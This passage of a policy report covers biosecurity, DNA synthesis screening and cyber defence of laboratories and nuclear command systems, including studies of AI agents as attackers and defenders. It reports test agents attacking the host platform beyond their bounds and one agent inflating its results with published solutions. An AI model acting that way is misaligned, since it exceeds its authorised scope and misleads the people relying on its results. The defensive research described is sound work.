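| Signed order | Changes between the scientist and the machine | A harmful order from an authorised account |
| Sequence screening | Requests for known dangerous material | Hazards that scientists have not yet recognised |
| Customer screening | False identities and unexplained requests | A trusted customer with bad intentions |
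| Tamper-resistant record | Somebody hiding an order later | Stopping the order before delivery |
| Human release | Automatic delivery of sensitive material | A specialist who receives false information |

Requiring a person to approve material before its release works only if reviewers have time to check orders properly. If a supplier receives 1,000 orders a day and a specialist needs half an hour for each, reviewing them all would take 500 hours. If screening software flags 1 percent for review, the work takes five hours, which one person can manage. Until the specialist decides, the finished material should stay in a locked compartment that the person or AI placing the order cannot open.

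Cloud labs need a similar control for experiments, because a harmless sequence can be used in harmful work. An AI agent that orders one routine step at a time may never trigger a review, so the laboratory should examine the whole project before opening an account and again when the project's purpose changes. The robots should also have fixed limits on which materials they can reach, and a cloud lab that tests enzymes, for example, does not need to store dangerous viruses.

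### DNA screening becomes compulsory for some

American companies began screening nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written software to check orders.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist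 who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The approved software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This is perhaps the most valuable change, because an attacker whose order is refused faces very few consequences unless someone reports it, which may lead to an investigation.

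New benchtop synthesisers must run only jobs that the approved software has authorised. This conflicts with the advice to isolate dangerous equipment, because the synthesiser will normally need a connection to the screening service. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. A laboratory that connects its synthesiser should at least keep it on a different network from the fans, doors and freezers.

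The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and companies. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports the views of several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many machines that laboratories already own, which manufacturers may offer to replace but don't have to. She adds that scientists can modify pathogens without synthesising them from scratch.

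The technical evidence on screening is fairly encouraging. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four recently improved screening programs on pieces of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two programs detected even short pieces reliably, and upgrades improved the other two. But the test covered only certain kinds of redesign, and the paper calls for new approaches that rely less on comparing sequences.

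Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), funders at the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio, set goals for the whole industry in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want legitimate scientists to get DNA cheaply and without much trouble, which matters for security because checks that delay everybody's work for weeks will encourage scientists to look for ways around them.

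Bills in both chambers of Congress would go further than the funding policy, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one that covers every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American law cannot bind every supplier abroad, but Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might adopt the rules to keep selling to American customers. The paper also notes separate efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

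### Would an attacker make the pathogen elsewhere?

Protecting laboratories that already hold a pathogen may seem pointless if someone can make it from synthetic DNA. Researchers made poliovirus this way more than twenty years ago, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that the technical barriers to making harmful agents from scratch are falling rapidly. AI can also give a novice some of the advice that once required an experienced colleague. A terrorist who has a choice will presumably avoid a building with guards and cameras.

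This is a good reason not to spend everything on laboratories, but they still need protection because attackers compare the routes open to them. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of making a pathogen and a 2 percent chance of stealing one. Halving the chance of theft achieves nothing if the attacker was going to make the pathogen anyway. But if better DNA screening cuts the chance of making it to 1 percent, theft becomes the more promising route, so laboratory security matters more as screening improves.

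Making a pathogen also takes practical skill, suitable equipment and time, and the result may not work. A laboratory's stock has already been grown successfully, and the laboratory's notes explain how. Some collections contain strains that are unavailable elsewhere. An attacker with access to a well-equipped laboratory could also use its machines to make a new pathogen instead of stealing one, so the two routes partly overlap.

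Above all, substitution explains only the behaviour of attackers who want a pathogen and could use a recipe instead. It doesn't apply to criminals who lock a diagnostic laboratory's computers for ransom, or to an AI agent that disturbs the ventilation while doing something else. The laboratory is at risk from them because its equipment is on a network they happened to reach.

### Many laboratories and few guards

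Mazeaud and Kastelic estimate that the world has about 51 level 4 laboratories, with 18 more under construction or planned. If each laboratory had an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of a serious digital breach, the chance of at least one breach in ten years would be 40 percent for 51 laboratories and 50 percent for 69. For ten nuclear sites with the same individual risk, it would be less than 10 percent. To match that combined risk, each of the 69 laboratories would need about one-seventh the annual risk of a nuclear site, usually with far less money.

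These invented figures exaggerate the danger because most breaches would not release anything, and many dangerous pathogens, including anthrax, hardly ever spread from person to person. They also understate it because there are far more laboratories at level 3 than at level 4, and some level 3 laboratories work with viruses that do spread. Reed and Dunaway count more than 200,000 American laboratories at levels 2 to 4.

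Nuclear sites also have protections that a university cannot get, such as armed guards, secret equipment and staff whose main job is security. A laboratory often shares its network with thousands of students, uses the same ventilation controllers as an office block, and depends on an IT department that also supports the library. But it doesn't have to act within minutes of a distant order. It can lock its freezers, stop experiments and cut its outside connections for a week, which a nuclear command system could not do.

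A laboratory with little money should start with the cheapest measures. A mechanical pressure gauge costs roughly $100, and a separate switch and horn need not cost much more. Seals, paper lists and regular counts are also cheap, although they take staff time. Wiring the fans together and moving their controls off the university network cost more in an old building, and are best done during a planned renovation. Few laboratories can afford their own specialist in industrial security, so governments and research funders could pay for a standard design and for engineers to visit each site.

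They could also reduce the number of sites that need this protection. A diagnostic laboratory may have to handle a dangerous virus during an outbreak, but it can often destroy the samples afterwards or send them to a national collection. Sending samples away has its own risks, and poorer countries may reasonably object if the collections and the research that depends on them end up abroad. Regional collections under shared control would answer part of that objection, but there would be a few more collections to guard.

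## Testing, detecting intrusions and recovering

Some attackers will get past the guards, locks and separate networks, so the owner of a high-consequence system also has to detect them, limit the damage and get the equipment working again. Detecting them can be the hardest part. At Petro Rabigh, specialists missed the malware after the first shutdown, and investigators found it only after a second shutdown two months later.

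### Traffic, physics and decoys

Control networks are easier to watch than office networks because their traffic is repetitive. A ventilation controller may answer the same few requests from the same two computers every second for years. Defenders can record this traffic for a few weeks, list which machines communicate and which commands they use, and set an alarm for anything else. If an intruder was already active during the recording, though, the list will include the intruder's traffic. An intruder who takes over a trusted computer and sends ordinary commands also looks normal, and Booz Allen's models mostly worked this way.

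Security companies used to give rare equipment little attention. Alspach quotes Victor Wieczorek, a security executive, as saying there could be just 12 of a given control system in the world, which makes it hard to justify developing protection for it. He expects AI agents to make such custom work affordable. That would help the owners of old laboratory controls, and perhaps also the owners of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, much of whose equipment is unique.

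Defenders can also check whether readings are physically consistent with each other. If a gauge shows normal suction in a laboratory while the exhaust fan's motor is drawing no current, one of the readings must be wrong. An intruder who wants to hide a stopped fan has to falsify both readings and keep them consistent when the pressure changes, as it does whenever somebody opens a door.

A decoy is a fake controller, file or account that has no real use. Staff have no reason to touch it, so almost any contact is suspicious and false alarms are rare. If a network has 14 real controllers and six decoys, an intruder who probes five of them at random has an 87 percent chance of touching at least one decoy. An intruder who listens to network traffic first may do better, because a carelessly built decoy doesn't send the messages that real controllers exchange all day.

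All these methods depend on records that intruders haven't altered. An intruder can erase logs stored on a compromised machine, so each machine should immediately copy every entry to a separate system that can add entries but not change them. That system should also restrict who can read them, as one of the experiments below shows.

### Replayed signals at a Purdue reactor

In a replay attack, an intruder records genuine sensor readings and plays them back to hide what the equipment is doing, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) tests a way to detect this with data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. In the paper's scenario, an operator presses the emergency shutdown button, but the screens keep showing steady high power.

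The researchers chose nine of the reactor's more than 2,000 signals. Three measure the nuclear reaction, three give the positions of the control rods, and three record whether each rod is moving in, moving out or still. They trained a neural network on data from full runs of the reactor and from emergency shutdowns. The network compresses the last ten seconds of readings and then rebuilds them. Because it was trained only on normal operation, it rebuilds normal readings accurately and unusual combinations badly, so a large error triggers an alarm. A second program estimates how much each signal contributed to the error, to identify the signals that are probably false.

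For the attacks, the researchers replayed 20 seconds of steady readings five times, starting just after the shutdown. They falsified one signal in the first test, two in the second, and so on up to six. The system identified the falsified signals in every test and correctly marked 95 to 99 percent of each replay. It needed about ten seconds to do so, because a real shutdown at first looks much like steady operation.

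The choice of alarm threshold matters a great deal.

| Alarm threshold | Normal data classified correctly | Test with one false signal | Test with six false signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 98% |

At the middle setting, the system wrongly flagged about 3 percent of normal data, which would mean about 43 minutes of false alarms a day. The true figure would probably be lower because the errors cluster when the reactor changes power. The attack-test scores also look better than they are, because only 100 of the roughly 800 seconds in each test contained false readings. A system that never raised an alarm would have been right about 87 percent of the time, so the 86 percent in the bottom row is no better than having no detector.

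A bigger limitation is that the three signals for rod movement were never falsified in the tests. The researchers left them unaltered so that the network could compare them with the false readings. An intruder who replayed all nine signals together would show a reactor running steadily, with consistent readings. Defenders therefore need at least one measurement that the intruder cannot falsify, such as one from a gauge with its own wiring.

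### AI attackers against AI defenders

AISI's Zero Energy range and its earlier ones had no defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker running Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without them. On static ranges, which had no defenders, the attacker's success rate was 41 to 100 percent, measured by the machines it took over or the "flags" it captured, which are hidden markers that prove an attacker got in. The paper reports that adding AI defenders, which could change passwords, block traffic, stop suspicious programs, isolate machines and set up decoys, cut this to between 0 and 55 percent.

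| Test network | Defender | Attacker's result alone | Attacker's result against the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 6 of 6 flags | None |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 20 of 30 flags | None |
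| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 11 machines in under 5 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines | None |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 16 machines | None |

The headline range of 0 to 55 percent leaves out the worst results. A defender on only one machine barely helped, because the attacker went through neighbouring machines. On the company network, alias2-mini failed to protect any machine.

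The company network also shows why monitoring systems need protection. The Claude defender changed all the staff passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a record of the defender's own commands, including a new administrator's password. The defender still made the attack take three times as long, which might give people enough time to intervene.

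Alias2-mini noticed the attacker on the same network in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Claude. But it changed no passwords, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out. On the last network, it put its blocking rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack, which failed anyway because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated guesses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think better instructions would close much of the gap between the models. That would help isolated sites, which cannot send their data to a large model in an outside data centre. On this evidence, though, such a site would gain more from good passwords than from a small AI defender.

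These tests probably overstate how well the defenders would do in a real attack. On the company network and the health and government network, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, full maps and administrators' passwords. The attacker was noisy despite being instructed to be stealthy. Most results also come from a single run. The scoring didn't account for whether legitimate users could still work, and on the 30-machine network, the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. On a ventilation network, blocking that much traffic might cause the very disruption the attacker wanted.

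### An agent that restarts the plant

Software that defends operational technology (OT) has to weigh the harm of acting against the harm of waiting. For *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two simulated water tanks. They attacked it repeatedly over 14 days of running time and used the recorded traffic to train a defending agent.

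Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of the data packets crossing different parts of the network. It then does nothing, resets one computer, resets one tank's process while it is running, or resets everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and passwords, which removes the intruder but may interrupt the process.

The agent learned from penalties. It lost 10 points for each period in which the attacker controlled a tank and 3 points each time it reset a process. With these penalties, a reset lowers the expected loss within one period if the chance of tampering exceeds 30 percent. If the penalty for a reset were 9 points, the chance would have to exceed 90 percent. The people who set the penalties therefore decide how readily the agent interrupts the plant, and a laboratory's biosafety staff should have a say in setting them.

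The best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did. However, Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that this version relied on a description of how its attacker behaved, which a real defender would not have. Le and Stadler did not test it on unfamiliar kinds of attack and left operational safety for future work.

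Speed is the main argument for such an agent. If an intruder needs 16 minutes to reach the controls, a defender that acts every 30 seconds has about 32 chances to intervene, while a person may still be driving to the site. But the agent makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly reset a process in one of every thousand intervals with no intruder, the plant would have about three needless interruptions daily. An attacker who learned what triggers a reset could cause interruptions without reaching the controllers.

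A defending agent is also a valuable target because it needs so much access. In one trial by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacker sharing a computer with the defender read the defender's instructions, found administrators' passwords in them and got around all the defender's protections. The cheapest defence in their study, a single agent with control of every machine, would do the most harm if an attacker took it over.

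As with other AI assistants, a cautious site could let the agent act alone on office computers but only advise staff about the equipment. The advice could be as simple as a screen showing the probability that an intruder controls each machine, as Pogorelec suggests.

### Stopping safely, or not stopping at all

A laboratory has a fairly good safe state, because staff can seal the rooms, lock the freezers and suspend work for days while engineers look for the intruder. The freezers still need power, any animals need care, and a diagnostic laboratory may be badly needed during an outbreak. But stopping rarely makes a release more likely, so staff should stop work when in doubt.

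Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems cannot be shut down to remove malware. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) states that the American system must operate at all times, including during and after an attack. If a country shut down its warning and command networks, a rival might see a chance to strike. The country's own leaders, or a system such as Russia's Perimeter, might also treat the silence as the start of an attack.

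Different parts of a nuclear force need different safe states. A weapon should stay locked when its electronics fail, while a communication link should switch to a duplicate. Engineers can remove malware from one duplicate at a time, as long as the others do not share the same flaw. If malware has reached them all, the force needs a reduced mode that officers planned in advance, perhaps with older radios and paper codes. This mode would be slower and carry less information, so leaders should expect to make fewer and simpler decisions while using it.

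### Manual control, backups and spares

Few sites can stop for long, so most need a way to work without the compromised computers. In 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers changed passwords at water and sewage utilities in 12 American states, leaving operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, some operators had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. Manual control requires printed instructions, staff who have practised recently, and local switches that bypass the network. A laboratory that replaces its last manual damper with a motorised one saves some maintenance but can no longer adjust airflow by hand.

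Backups help only if at least one is older than the intrusion. The malicious SolarWinds updates went out about nine months before anyone discovered them, so a customer that kept three months of backups might have had no clean copy. A site can keep a few much older copies offline, together with the original software for each controller and a printed cryptographic hash of that software. An old copy will lack recent changes to the pathogen inventory, which staff must re-enter from paper records. It also contains the flaw that let the intruder in, so engineers should fix the flaw and change the passwords before they reconnect anything.

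Reinstalling software may not remove malware from the lowest levels of a controller, so replacing the device may be safer. Sites usually buy spares for random faults, which tend to come one at a time. An attacker could disable 20 identical controllers at a site that has only two spares, so the site must decide in advance to use them for the exhaust fans before less important equipment. Spares should stay off the network until they are needed, and staff should switch them on occasionally to check that they work.

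Drills test whether these measures work. On a day when no samples are open, a laboratory can blank its control screens without warning and time how long staff take to check the mechanical gauge, stop work and switch to manual control. A second, harder drill can leave the screens on but show a false reading.

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, holds an exercise every year. According to the legal reference site PolicyRisk, its commander must send the Pentagon the main findings within 30 days, including any problems, on nuclear command, control and communications and on leaders' decisions. Congress's defence committees must get an unedited copy within 60 days. This makes it harder for officials to hide an embarrassing result, although the public will probably never see it.

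### Rehearsals, audits and reviews

An organisation's own staff may miss faults they have lived with for years, or prefer not to report them. Outsiders can help in very different ways.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, uses AI to rehearse attacks. The laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA, a system built on Claude. A defender gives ALOHA a written description of a known attack, and it rebuilds the attack and runs it against an offline copy of the target. The defenders then improve their protections and run the attack again. On a model of a water treatment plant, ALOHA took three hours to handle an attack with more than 100 steps. By the laboratory's own estimate, this would normally take weeks, but even a much smaller speedup would let defenders repeat the test after every change.

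A rehearsal of a known attack cannot show whether a new one would work, but ALOHA can improvise a little. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when one of the tools supplied by the researchers failed in a summer 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed and found another way to achieve the same result. By the time Anthropic published the results, Sonnet 4 was no longer among its best models.

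In *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), Congress's auditors at the GAO checked whether the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibility for it. The agency had fully adopted four of the six in its ordinary IT but none in its operational technology (OT), which includes manufacturing machines and building controls. Three of its seven main contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

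In May 2023, GAO found that NNSA had not fully carried out any of its recommendations, and MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* reported that work on individual OT and weapons systems was still in the "early stages". GAO now lists all nine recommendations as implemented, but it closed most of them because NNSA had produced a new directive, plan or strategy, which does not prove that the equipment is secure. In July 2025, ten months after NNSA issued its revised directive, attackers got into some of its systems through SharePoint.

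A law reproduced in LegalFix's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess every year whether the NC3 system could operate through a cyberattack. They know the system better than any outsider, but one of them also runs it, which makes the assessment less independent. The findings are secret, but Breaking Defense reported that the first assessment led Congress to require a plan for carrying out its recommendations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) describes a more independent check that began in January, an audit of how well the department reduces cyber risks to its high-risk NC3 systems.

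A fail-safe review is broader than any of these because it examines everything that might lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, including false warnings and the procedures people follow. In the early 1990s, the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led one that identified several improvements, which the government later made. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* notes that nobody conducted another for three decades, until Congress ordered one in a defence law for 2022. The new review's results do not seem to be public.

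| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What secrecy hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rehearsal | Whether a known attack still works on a copy | New attacks, and differences between the copy and the real system | Little at a model water plant, but nearly everything for NC3 |
| GAO audit | Missing plans, duties and oversight | Whether an attacker could get in | Details of weapons and their flaws |
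| Yearly NC3 assessment | Weaknesses in the real system | Problems its own operators take for granted | All the findings |
| Fail-safe review | Dangerous combinations of technology, people and policy | Anything that changes after the review | Most of the evidence, and often the conclusions |

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker. But officials could publish the date of each test and who carried it out, along with the numbers of flaws found and fixed.

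### Testing against attackers that do not exist yet

Testers can't use next year's AI models, but they can give today's models advantages that make up for some of the difference. They can start the model inside the network with a valid password, the equipment manuals and the source code. DARPA did something similar in a test of its helicopter, when it gave the attackers control of the camera software. Testers can also switch off one barrier at a time, as if a better attacker had already defeated it, and check whether the others still stop the attack. They can also run the same test with several generations of models and increasing budgets. If each new model gets two steps further and only three steps remain, the owner should act before a model completes the attack.

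Such tests need a replica and strict isolation. When defenders blocked the attacking agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, some of the agents attacked the platform hosting the test until the researchers explicitly put it out of bounds. In another test, an agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the agent had looked up published solutions online.

If an AI attacker fails in all 300 test attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failures in a row, which would cost about $500,000 at $168 per run, the median price on Zero Energy. The result would apply only to that model with that budget, and a better model would have to be tested from scratch.

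A test result goes out of date even if nobody changes the system. If AI hacking skill keeps growing about sixfold a year, as AISI's February 2026 estimate implied, each annual assessment will test the system against much weaker attackers than it will face by the next one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says earlier reviews assumed that systems would behave largely as designed and that testing could adequately validate them. It warns that both assumptions may fail once a system contains AI. A supplier's update to an AI component can also invalidate earlier test results.

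Each test result should have an expiry date, and should expire early after events such as the release of a much stronger model, a new network connection, a change of supplier or a break-in at a similar site. Results from tests of physical safeguards last longer because they do not depend on the attacker's skill. For example, an engineer can order a waste tank's controller to open the drain while the waste is cold and confirm that the valve stays shut. That result holds until a part wears out or somebody changes the wiring.
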